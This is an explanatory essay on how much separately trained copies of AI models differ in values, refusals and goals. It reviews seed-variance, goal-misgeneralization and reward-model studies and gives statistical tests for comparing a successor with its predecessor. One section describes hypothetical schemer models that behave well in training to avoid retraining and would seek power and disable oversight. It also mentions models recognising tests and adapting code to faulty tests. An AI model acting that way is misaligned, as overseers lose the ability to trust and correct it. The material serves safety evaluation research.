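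In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, using models that predict the next word, as chat models do. The models' gender-bias scores also varied a lot, but the researchers suspected the tests, which were short and contained poor items. The same suspicion applies to a score based on 60 occupations. Sellam and colleagues did compare two of their copies more closely, using 25 pronoun programs for each, and got average scores of 0.37 and 0.57. The difference remained significant after they allowed for the small number of occupations, but they had picked the pair after noticing that one copy stood out.

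Accuracy was mostly stable across the PolyPythias runs, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, where training became unstable and scores fell. A company would presumably catch such a run with its capability tests, so it would not belong to the Rashomon set even though it came from the same recipe. Despite the stable accuracy, runs often disagreed on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of about 0.5. For a question with four equally popular options, that means two runs give the same answer about 62% of the time. The models were weak and made many errors, which left plenty of room for disagreement.

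### Repeating only the post-training

None of these early models had learned to refuse requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two released models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on each of two collections of harmless instructions, and repeated every run with five seeds. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, this share was 0.73 for one seed and 0.82 for another, a difference of about 40 requests.

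The seed may not explain that whole range, because the models also sampled their answers at random. At rates like these, one pass through 440 requests has a sampling error of at most about 2 points, and five passes by an unchanged model would typically span less than 5 points. The observed range is nearly twice as wide, but it was also the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length. With every seed, training on harmless instructions made the models more harmful. Raising the temperature also made the smaller model more harmful on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one seed could have concluded the opposite.

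Liu and colleagues, who trained models on mixtures of Democratic and Republican survey answers, repeated part of their experiment with three seeds. They scored each model by the share of its answers that matched the Democratic majority's, counting only questions on which it gave either party's majority answer. The seeds changed the order of the examples, the adapters' starting weights and any answers the model sampled during training, but not the pretrained models, which had 7 or 8 billion weights. The reruns did not cover disagreement between reward models, which can add variation in other training setups.

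The table gives the typical standard deviation between seeds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. DPO stands for direct preference optimization. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several answers and learns from their relative rewards.

| Training sequence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
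| SFT | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| SFT, DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

Two single runs would typically differ by the square root of 2 times these figures, or 2 to 11 percentage points. Adding DPO after SFT reduced the variation in all three models. Adding GRPO instead roughly doubled it in Qwen and nearly tripled it in OLMo, perhaps because the model's own random answers became part of its training, but reduced it in Llama by more than DPO did. A developer therefore couldn't safely assume that one model's figure applies to another.

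These figures are rough. Liu and colleagues averaged over eleven mixtures of opinion, but for each seed most of the sequences reused the same earlier training stages for all eleven, so the mixtures are not independent checks. The experiment with seeds also tested only rewordings of questions in the training data, and answers to questions that the training did not cover might vary more.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied a more drastic change, training models to write insecure code. Researchers had found in 2025 that this can make a model hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein took 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights and trained one version of each on insecure code and another on secure code, using two seeds for each model. They had both versions complete 240 sentences, such as one about what the speaker would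 do after a betrayal, and an AI judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as broadly misaligned if the insecure-code version scored significantly worse than the secure-code version.

Two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, three with just one, and seven with neither. A team that tried a single seed could have found a quarter of the models either misaligned or not, depending on the seed.

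Some of this disagreement comes from turning a score into a yes or no. One Llama-3.1-70B seed scored 0.99 points worse, which didn't count as significant, while one Qwen3-30B-Base seed scored 1.00 points worse, which did. Scores can also differ a good deal between seeds that get the same verdict. DeepSeek-V3.1 was clearly misaligned with both seeds, by 3.06 points with one and 4.42 with the other.

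When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice, which is much closer to the test's subjects, all 12 became misaligned. The seed seems to determine the result mainly when training pushes a model only weakly towards a behaviour.

### Refusals in 150 models

The studies above varied either pretraining or a later round of training, or used models that had never learned to refuse. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, varied both stages and measured refusal rates. They began with 75 pretrained models of 1 billion weights each, which another project had trained on 25 datasets with three seeds per dataset. They gave every model the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models.

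Each model answered 3,212 harmful requests 20 times. Its refusal rates on those requests form a refusal profile, which is a value profile limited to one kind of question. Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the profiles of each pair of models.

With only 20 answers per request, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues measured how much sampling alone lowers the correlation by comparing each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones, then adjusted the figures to correct for it.

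A correlation is hard to translate into refusal rates. If two profiles have the same average and the same standard deviation σ across requests, and their correlation is r, the typical difference between the models on a single request is

σ × √(2(1 − r))

The third column of the table uses an illustrative σ of 30 points. The last column takes the requests that one model refused at most one time in ten, and gives the share that the other model also refused that rarely.

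| What differs between the two models | Correlation | Typical difference on one request | Rarely refused by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed | 0.984 | 5 points | 75.0% |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 | 18 points | 60.9% |
| Pretraining seed and dataset | 0.779 | 20 points | 58.7% |

Two models from the same pretraining run have nearly the same profile. A new pretraining run on the same data changes the profile a great deal, and changing the data as well changes it only a little more. For all 25 datasets, the correlation between profiles was highest for models from the same run, lower for models from different runs on the same data, and lowest for models trained on different data. For one of the datasets, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in post-training with another public collection, and a new pretraining seed lowered the correlation by about as much as before.

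A model's profile is distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the closest match among the models with the other post-training seed. They found the right run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen requests.

The AI judge that labelled the answers missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, while a check against human labels suggested about 28%. If the judge repeated an error on similar answers, related models could look more alike than they are. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Models from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely than models from different runs, though the gap was somewhat smaller than with the judge's labels.

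### The overall refusal rate

The dataset matters much more for how often a model refuses overall than for which requests it refuses, so models from two runs on the same data can refuse about equally often but refuse different requests. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in the average refusal rate to the dataset, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are uncertain (the range for the dataset runs from 12% to 70%), but the contrast with the profiles is clear.

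Even the average takes more than one run to estimate reliably. A single model's overall rate had a standard deviation of 3.4 points around the average for its dataset. The datasets' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so chance differences between runs were about as large as the differences between datasets. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, the order contradicted the six-model averages 23% of the time. Using three pretraining runs per dataset would reduce the standard error from 3.4 points to 2.0.

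These results suggest that repeating only the post-training would understate the spread between full reruns, and far more on single requests than on the overall rate. If the variance shares also apply to the 3.4-point spread in the overall rate, post-training alone would give that rate a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, or roughly 60% of the full spread. On single requests, post-training reruns typically differ by 5 points, only about 30% of the 18 points between separate pretraining runs. If the successor uses the predecessor's pretrained model, though, much smaller changes in values become detectable.

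Reusing the original seed removed little of the variation from pretraining in the one model Chang and colleagues tested. They pretrained it twice more from that seed, and models from these reruns correlated with the original's models, and with one another, at only 0.844 on average. The average for different seeds on the same dataset was 0.814. The seed doesn't control every difference in how the graphics processors carry out the arithmetic, and small differences can grow over a long training run.

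They also trained models that shared only the starting weights or only the order of the data, and neither made the profiles measurably more alike. Apicella and colleagues had found that shared starting weights reduced disagreement in small networks trained on tables of data, but that result may not carry over to language models. In practice, each new pretraining run produces a new random sample from the possible models, whichever seed the developers enter.

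### Is the variation only test noise?

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that reruns really differ. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. Their accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best copy beat the worst by 1.4 points. But the copies that did well on one half of the test images did almost no better than average on the other half. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be only 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of similar images, so nearly all the apparent differences in quality came from the particular images in the test.

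This happened because the copies' errors were almost independent. For example, 36% of the copies classified one image correctly and 61% classified another correctly, but those that got the first one right were no more likely to get the second one right. Over many images, the errors averaged out.

That argument is about averages, and its premise is that individual answers vary. Jordan's copies were almost equally accurate, yet about 46% of pairs disagreed about the first image (2 × 0.36 × 0.64). For photographs, the total number of errors may be all that matters. But a company that wants to know whether its model approves of reading an employee's messages needs that particular answer, and an opposite shift on an unrelated question doesn't help.

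How far the objection applies to averages depends on the study. No single question's rate can have a standard deviation above 50 points, so if the rates varied independently between runs, the standard deviation of the average over n questions could not exceed 50 points divided by the square root of n. For the 3,212 requests that Chang and colleagues used, that limit is 0.9 points, but they found a standard deviation of 3.4. The runs must therefore differ in an overall tendency to refuse that affects many requests at once. Some of the requests resemble one another, which reduces the effective number of independent requests. But that number would have to fall to about 200, with every rate swinging between 0% and 100%, for independent changes to explain the result.

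The objection is stronger against Liu and colleagues' figures. Their study had at most 200 questions about party opinion, so independent changes on individual questions could produce a standard deviation of 0.035 or more. About half the figures in their table are no larger than that. Individual answers would still have changed from seed to seed, but the apparent movement towards one party could be due to which questions happened to be on the list.

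Jordan also found that averages do vary between reruns when training is unstable or when the test differs from the training data. When Jordan trained the larger version of BERT further on a small language task, the estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. For networks trained on photographs, the true spread was seven or eight times as large on sketches as on new photographs. Many value questions probably fall into the second case, since testers often ask about situations that post-training did not cover.

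### Single questions, averages and larger models

Models in the Rashomon set seem to differ fairly little in their averages over many questions. The refusal study's standard deviation of 3.4 points means that the overall refusal rates of two runs typically differ by about 5 points. Models seem to differ much more on single questions, typically by perhaps 18 points after a new pretraining run and 5 points after new post-training alone, if refusal rates vary across requests as much as assumed in the table.

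On these figures, the 10-point gap between the predecessor's 40% approval rate and the successor's 50% would be unremarkable if the company had pretrained the successor separately, because it concerns only one question. A 10-point gap in the average over thousands of refusals would be about two standard deviations, which would happen by chance only about once in 25 comparisons. But requests for harmful help differ from questions about workplace privacy, and the gender-bias results suggest that some averages vary far more than others, so the company would need to score reruns on its own questions.

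All the full reruns described here used models with at most 1 billion weights. Chang and colleagues repeated their comparison for one dataset at smaller sizes. The correlation between separate pretraining runs was 0.784 for 150 million weights, 0.770 for 300 million and 0.814 for 1 billion. These differences are too small, and the range of sizes too narrow, to extrapolate to models hundreds of times larger. The reruns were limited to small models because pretraining larger ones takes so much computing time. Chang and colleagues cite another group's ten pretraining runs of a model with 7 billion weights, each of which took about 15,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

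The evidence from larger models is mixed. The larger version of BERT was less stable than the smaller one in Jordan's experiment, and the only PolyPythias runs that went wrong were at the largest size. But in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the two models that became misaligned with both seeds were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights. A developer who used small models as stand-ins would have missed this behaviour. However, that study used only two seeds and trained adapters on fixed pretrained models, so it doesn't show how much full reruns vary.

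The 18-point figure could also be too high or too low for models of the size that companies now release, because their post-training could narrow or widen the spread. Companies can train a model heavily on the behaviours they care about, which may make every run give the same answer, as happened with the medical advice in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment. They also rely on reinforcement learning, which Chang and colleagues left out and which increased the variation in two of Liu and colleagues' three models.

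## Same behaviour in training, different goals outside it

After post-training, every rerun may give the same answers to the questions that training covered. The reruns can still have different values, because their answers may diverge in situations that training never included. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. They relate these models to the Rashomon set, but they mainly ask how the models behave on data from other sources.

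Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model of infection, early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people one patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not β or D separately. If cases grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, β could be 0.7 with D at 2 days, or 0.3 with D at 10 days. Both pairs fit the early counts equally well, but the first implies that about 4.5% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 30%. A study of how long patients stay infectious would help to choose between them, but more early counts would hardly help.

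Underspecification differs from a misleading pattern in the training data. One skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training photographs, so training for accuracy on them would favour any model that used it, and reruns would probably share the flaw. Reruns of an underspecified recipe have different flaws, which testers can find by comparing them, but comparison won't expose a flaw that all the reruns share.

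### Fifty image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs the average fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs was at best a weak predictor of accuracy on the pixelated ones, so a developer could not have relied on it to choose the copy that handled pixelation best.

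The copies also disagreed more about unfamiliar images. Two copies typically gave different labels to 24.5% of ordinary photographs of 113 kinds of object, and to 50.9% of photographs that showed the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Part of this increase arose because the copies labelled only 25.9% of the unusual photographs correctly, and more errors leave more room for disagreement. D'Amour and colleagues therefore tested whether some copies were consistently better than others. The differences in accuracy were no larger than random errors would produce on the ordinary photographs, but clearly larger on the unusual ones (p = 0.002). Jordan's image networks showed the same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

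Another of their experiments is more relevant to values. They built 100 models from five pretraining runs of a large version of BERT and had them rate how similar two sentences are. As with Sellam and colleagues' copies, performance on the main task predicted gender bias poorly. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, but the correlation between a model's gendered ratings of occupations and the real share of women in them ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

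### Agents that learned the same task and chose different objects

Researchers can study goals more directly in agents that choose where to go than in stereotyped ratings, which are a kind of bias. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent competently pursues something its designers didn't intend. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went to the gem, as if it had learned to seek yellow things rather than lines.

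That experiment was flawed because the software shrank each picture before passing it to the agent, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) built a simpler version with pure colours, a 5 × 5 maze and no dead ends. Each training run took about 40 minutes of graphics-processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

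They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their seed, which set their starting weights and training mazes. They then put two objects in each of 1,000 new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first. An agent on its way to one object crosses the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference. They also recorded the number of steps, to distinguish agents with different goals from agents that were lost. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, and a randomly moving one needed about 96.

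Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one and retested the same 100 agents. Many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, and most agents in both groups reached their preferred object efficiently. Both tests were unfamiliar to the agents, but only the second showed how much the seed affected their preferences.

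The explanation lies in how the network receives a picture, as three separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line from either grid, and nothing in training favoured one over the other. An agent that relied on the red grid would have trouble detecting a green line and would go to the gem. An agent that relied on the green grid could detect both objects, and presumably chose the line because its shape was familiar.

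To test this, they trained 100 new agents in mazes with plain black backgrounds, where a red line is invisible in the green grid. The agents split about evenly between a red line and a green line, though many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, the agents that chose green over red should also choose the yellow gem over the red line. They mostly did, but the first preference explained only 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well.

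Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and gave them 11 different choices. Only one agent was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one training run in 512 produces a model with some unusual goal, a company that reran its recipe 20 times would have a 96% chance of never seeing that goal, and would need about 1,500 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

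These are tiny networks in an artificial world, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that their mazes may have been too uniform for the agents to learn any meaningful general rule. Language models train on far more varied material, which should resolve many such ambiguities, but it can't resolve those present throughout the material, and nobody has a list of them.

### Reward models that agree until someone uses them

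Some of the ambiguity in a language model's training comes from its reward model. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one in each. The reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one answer to the other. The prediction uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores in place of strengths. Developers can have the language model write several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a method known as best-of-n. They can also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

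Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined how much a reward model's random seed matters. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, then trained each copy five times on human judgements, giving 25 reward models per size for each task. At the largest size, with 3 billion weights, the 25 models for summaries matched people's preferences in 71.4% of comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For replies from an assistant, the average was 69.2% and the standard deviation 0.6 points. The models for each task were so close in accuracy that, by this usual test, a developer could have used any of them.

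Eisenstein and colleagues then had the reward models choose the best of 16 new answers. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant replies and at all three sizes. This could exaggerate the conflict, because a tiny difference in scores can change the choice between two almost equally good answers. But the scores suggest a more serious disagreement. The answer one reward model chose got significantly lower scores from reward models with different pretraining seeds than from those with the same pretraining seed, and this difference remained in larger models.

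Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to write summaries that scored highly with one reward model, and every 2,000 steps they had the other reward models rank a sample of the output. The rankings agreed less as training went on. They differed most between reward models with different pretraining seeds, and when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was weak. The reward models had learned from a fixed set of human comparisons, and training pushed the language model towards text unlike anything in that set. Such text could score highly with the reward model used in training but lower with the others.

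A developer who repeats the post-training but reuses the old reward model will miss a source of variation. The reruns will all drift towards whatever that reward model scores highly, so their spread will be too narrow. If the developer trained a new reward model for the successor, each rerun of the predecessor's recipe should also have a new one.

Later work suggests that the size of the problem depends on the subject. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models with identical data and settings. On a scale from 1 to 20, the ten scores for the same answer typically had a standard deviation of about 2 points. Some of this variation is harmless, because a reward model that scores everything 2 points higher still ranks the answers in the same order. Banerjee et al. therefore also measured how much the models disagreed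 about the difference in score between a good answer and a bad one. The variance of this difference averaged 2.37 for ordinary chat and 1.56 for safety questions, but only 0.09 for reasoning problems. The models may have agreed more about reasoning problems because these have correct answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the variance for a harder set of chat questions was only 0.80.

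In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), the same three researchers describe an ensemble of ten reward models that all started from one released model, Gemma-2B. Because the ten models share their pretraining, the ensemble can't show the effect of differences in pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the larger source of disagreement. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma had systematically different values even after training on the same data with the same settings.

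Reward models can agree without having learned what people wanted. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five reward models, hoping that their errors would cancel out, and this improved the output somewhat. But in the human comparisons for the assistant task, about 8% of the answers were lists, and people preferred and rejected them about equally often. After reinforcement learning with the averaged scores, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Three of the five reward models, each used alone, led to about the same share. Most of the reward models therefore shared a preference for lists that was not in the human data.

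### Several motivations, one reward

Reward models differ in which answers they score highly. Even if they all agreed, language models could learn to give the same high-scoring answers for different reasons. The behavioural selection model is an informal causal account of how this could happen. When an action earns a high reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the computations in the network that led to it, so the computations that survive training tend to be those whose effects helped preserve them. In this account, a motivation is a computation that favours actions that seem likely to bring about a particular outcome.

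Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. An agent that pursued reward for its own sake would write programs that did well on both. An agent that pursued some long-term outcome in the outside world would do the same if it had worked out that its developers would retrain or discard it for low scores. Researchers call this second kind of agent a schemer. A third agent might have no general aim, only narrow habits that together happened to suit the training tasks. All three could write the same programs and earn the same reward.

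After release, the three models might behave very differently. The reward-seeker would probably keep following anything that resembled a training signal. The schemer would have a reason to gain power and disable oversight, since power helps with almost any long-term aim. The bundle of habits might behave much as before or fail in new situations, depending on the habits.

Developers could try to separate these candidates by credibly offering a high reward for something harmful. The reward-seeker would take the offer. The schemer would probably refuse, because accepting would give the developers a reason not to release it. But an agent that did just what its developers intended would refuse too, so the test would not distinguish the worst candidate, the schemer, from the best.

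Training doesn't always reward good and bad motivations equally. Suppose one of the tests contains a mistake. An agent that writes a correct program fails that test, while one that adapts its program to the mistake passes and gets a higher reward. The intended motivation then stays among the equally good candidates only if the tolerance is wide enough to cover the difference in reward.

Equal reward also doesn't make the candidates equally likely. Some people argue that schemers are a likely result because so many long-term aims would produce the same good behaviour in training. Critics reply that counting these aims is uninformative without evidence about which ones neural networks tend to learn. The Rashomon set has the same limitation, since it includes every good model regardless of how often training would produce it.

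Another objection is that the account leaves out reflection. A capable AI might reason about its own aims, or read notes that earlier copies left in a shared memory, and arrive at motivations that training never selected. The account's author accepts this, and allows that reflection might turn out to be the main influence on what AI systems pursue. But the author argues that the account is still useful in the short to medium term, and that it is worth distinguishing between motivations because the same behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes later.

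That seems a reasonable defence of a simplified model, but the concession matters when comparing values. A value profile describes a model at the time of the test, and the model's values may change if it keeps learning or accumulating notes. The account is also an argument rather than an experimental result. The maze agents support its first step, that training can reward agents equally and still leave them pursuing different goals, but they are far too simple to support the rest.

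### Identical behaviour with different internals

The models in these experiments did about equally well in training but didn't behave identically. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) study policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. They use a stricter condition, defining the Rashomon effect for policies as identical behaviour with different internal workings, so ambiguity and discrepancy are zero by definition within the original task.

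Researchers trained 100 small networks to drive a simulated taxi, which has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. All the networks learned from the same record of an expert's choices, and only the random seed differed. To compare them exactly, the researchers used a model checker, a program that works through every situation a network's choices can lead to. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. Internally, the order of importance of the inputs often differed among these 82. Fuel, for instance, was the second most important input for some and the third for others.

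Gross and colleagues took five policies that behaved identically and asked for more jobs. The table gives each policy's chance of completing them all.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

Adding one job separated policies that no test of the original task could have distinguished. The figures measure success, so they show hidden differences in competence but don't show that any taxi was pursuing a different goal. Gross and colleagues do not establish which internal differences lead to which failures, leaving that for later work, so a developer could not have used the rankings to pick policy 2 in advance.

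The exact comparison was possible only because the taxi's world is small, whereas no one can work through every conversation a language model might have. When two language models appear to behave identically, testers have only observed that they gave the same answers to the questions asked so far.

### Questions that separate the candidates

A value profile built from familiar questions will tend to understate how much the values of equally good models differ. Suppose that scores from reruns of the predecessor's recipe have a standard deviation of 1 point on questions like those in post-training and 10 points on unfamiliar ones. Testers who ask only familiar questions will miss most of the variation between reruns, along with any change in the successor that appears only on unfamiliar questions. Testers who apply the standard deviation from familiar questions to unfamiliar ones will overstate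 the significance of changes, because they will treat an 8-point change as 8 standard deviations when it is less than one.

The maze experiments suggest how to write better questions. The informative mazes were those in which colour and shape led to different objects. Suppose that in every training example about reading an employee's messages, company policy forbids it, the employee objects, and a reviewer who dislikes snooping will see the answer. A model could learn to refuse for any of these reasons. Testers can change one circumstance at a time and compare the model's answers with those expected under each candidate goal.

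| Situation | Goal: follow company policy | Goal: respect the employee's wishes | Goal: win the reviewer's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Policy allows reading | approves | refuses | refuses |
| Employee consents | refuses | approves | refuses |
| No reviewer will see the answer | refuses | refuses | approves |

Testers can't distinguish the goals using the first row, however many times they ask the question. Each of the other rows singles out one goal. Real models will be less clear-cut, since a model might give some weight to all three considerations and approve only when two of them change at once. The last row is also hard to test, because the testers will read the answer and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

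A table like this covers only the goals that its writers have thought of. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran into this problem when they trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible in only one of the three colour grids, so the agents should all have learned the same thing. Yet when offered a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, and the researchers could not explain why, even though they had designed the mazes and knew everything about the training. A company that trains a language model on trillions of words would find it much harder to list the possible goals.

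Testers can also search for informative questions without a theory, by putting a large and varied pool of questions to several reruns and keeping those on which the reruns disagree most. They should then measure the spread on fresh reruns, because questions chosen for their disagreement will look more variable in the original reruns than they really are. The search can't find a peculiarity that all the reruns share, such as the fondness for lists, and a handful of reruns will almost certainly miss a goal that appears once in 512 runs.

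Another approach is to predict a model's goals from its training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried this with maze agents that had trained on one object or on two in succession. They tested the agents on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, some of them with colours and shapes the agents had never seen. The choices were orderly enough that when the researchers scored each object using some of the pairings, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the others.

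Their method treats an object's value to the agent as the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training raises the goal object's value to a fixed level by adding to the values of that object's colour and shape. In a simplified case, the level is 4 and training adds equally to both. An agent that learns to reach a red cross ends up with red at 2 and cross at 2. The developers then train it to reach a red ring. The ring starts with a value of 2 because it is red, so training adds only 1 to red and 1 to ring. Red is now at 3, cross at 2 and ring at 1, so the red ring is worth 4 and the red cross is worth 5. The agent would pass every test of its second task, where the ring is the only object in the maze, but would still tend to choose a red cross if one were also there.

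Brown and Young's real agents behaved in broadly this way. Values from the first stage persisted through the second, and a feature that both goals shared hindered the agents from learning new ones. After fitting the method to agents with one stage of training, Brown and Young could predict the choices of agents with two. The order of the stages mattered less than the example suggests, since a version of the method that ignored the order did almost as well.

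A similar method for language models would be valuable because it could help testers find goals left over from pretraining or an earlier round of post-training. But Brown and Young knew in advance that colour and shape were the relevant features, and nobody has a list of the relevant features for a language model. They also trained each agent with a single seed, so their method predicts what a training recipe tends to produce, not how much its reruns will vary. Rules of thumb may not carry over between settings either. Shape influenced their agents' choices more than colour did, whereas the agent in the 2022 experiment seemed to follow colour.

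For now, it is practical to combine questions that separate known candidates with questions on which the predecessor's reruns disagree. Testers can find both kinds before the successor exists, so they can fix the list in advance. Neither kind is sure to reveal a goal that only the successor's recipe produces. To have some chance of noticing such a goal, testers should also add a random sample from the whole pool, including questions on which all the predecessor's reruns agreed.

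## Testing whether a successor falls outside the spread

Once the list of questions is ready, testers can check in four steps whether the successor differs from its predecessor by more than retraining would explain.

1. Before anyone sees the successor's answers, fix the questions, the number of answers to each, the model settings, the rule for raising an alarm and the reference set. (Of the three reference sets described earlier, this test uses reruns of the predecessor's recipe.)
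2. Rerun that recipe and put the questions to every resulting model.
3. Put the same questions to the successor under the same conditions.
4. Compare the successor's answers with the spread among the reruns.

The first step stops a team from excusing an awkward result by changing the questions or widening the reference set afterwards.

"The same conditions" includes the number of answers. If each rerun gives 10,000 answers to a question and the successor gives only 100, the successor will sometimes fall outside the spread through sampling error alone.

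### Five runs and a successor

Suppose five models trained with the old recipe approve of cancelling a customer's order without asking first in 60%, 62%, 63%, 65% and 70% of their answers. The mean is 64% and the standard deviation is 3.8 points. The successor approves in 74% of its answers.

A common rule of thumb puts 95% of cases within two standard deviations of the mean, which here gives a range of 56% to 72% and puts the successor outside. But that rule assumes that the testers know the true mean and standard deviation, and five runs give only rough estimates of both. The correct range for one further run is

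mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of runs and s is their standard deviation. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the scatter of the new run and 1/n for the error in the mean. The multiplier t allows for the error in s. It comes from Student's t distribution and is 2.78 for five runs. The result is 64 ± 11.6, or about 52% to 76%. The successor approves more often than every run of the old recipe and is still inside.

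Statisticians call this a prediction interval. It is easy to confuse with the confidence interval for the mean, which here runs from 59% to 69% and gives the probable range of the recipe's long-run average. A tester who used that interval would wrongly flag the 70% run, which came from the old recipe.

The range shrinks quickly with the first few extra runs and slowly after that. The table assumes that the mean stays at 64 and the standard deviation at 3.8.

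| Runs of the old recipe | Standard deviations either side | 95% range for one further run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 | 5% to 100% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 45% to 83% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 52% to 76% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 55% to 73% |
| 20 | 2.1 | 56% to 72% |

With ten runs, 74% would have been outside. Two runs are almost useless, because nearly any successor would be inside.

Five runs also make the test insensitive. The new recipe would have to move the average approval rate by about 16 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Unlimited reruns of the old recipe would only reduce this to about 11 points, because the successor is still a single run, subject to random variation. To detect smaller changes reliably, the company has to rerun the successor's recipe as well.

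Testers should also decide in advance which direction of change to test for. If they had decided to look only for increases, they could have put the whole 5% risk of a false alarm at the upper end. The limit would then be 73%, and the successor, at 74%, would fall outside it. Testers who choose the direction after seeing the 74% double their risk of a false alarm.

### Ranks instead of a bell curve

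The formula assumes that approval rates from different runs follow a bell curve. This is a poor assumption when the rates are close to 0% or 100%, where the range can extend to impossible values, or when the runs split into two groups, as some of the maze agents did. If three runs approve in 10% of their answers and two in 90%, the formula gives a range that covers 0% to 100%. A successor at 50% would fall inside that range, although no run of the old recipe had a rate near 50%.

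A rank test avoids the assumption. If the new recipe changes nothing, the successor is as likely as any earlier run to rank highest. With five earlier runs, that chance is one in six, or 17%, so ranking above all five is weak evidence of a change. A one-sided result at the 5% level requires at least 19 runs of the old recipe, with the successor the highest of the 20 models. Testing for both rises and falls requires 39, because the successor could then be the highest or the lowest of 40.

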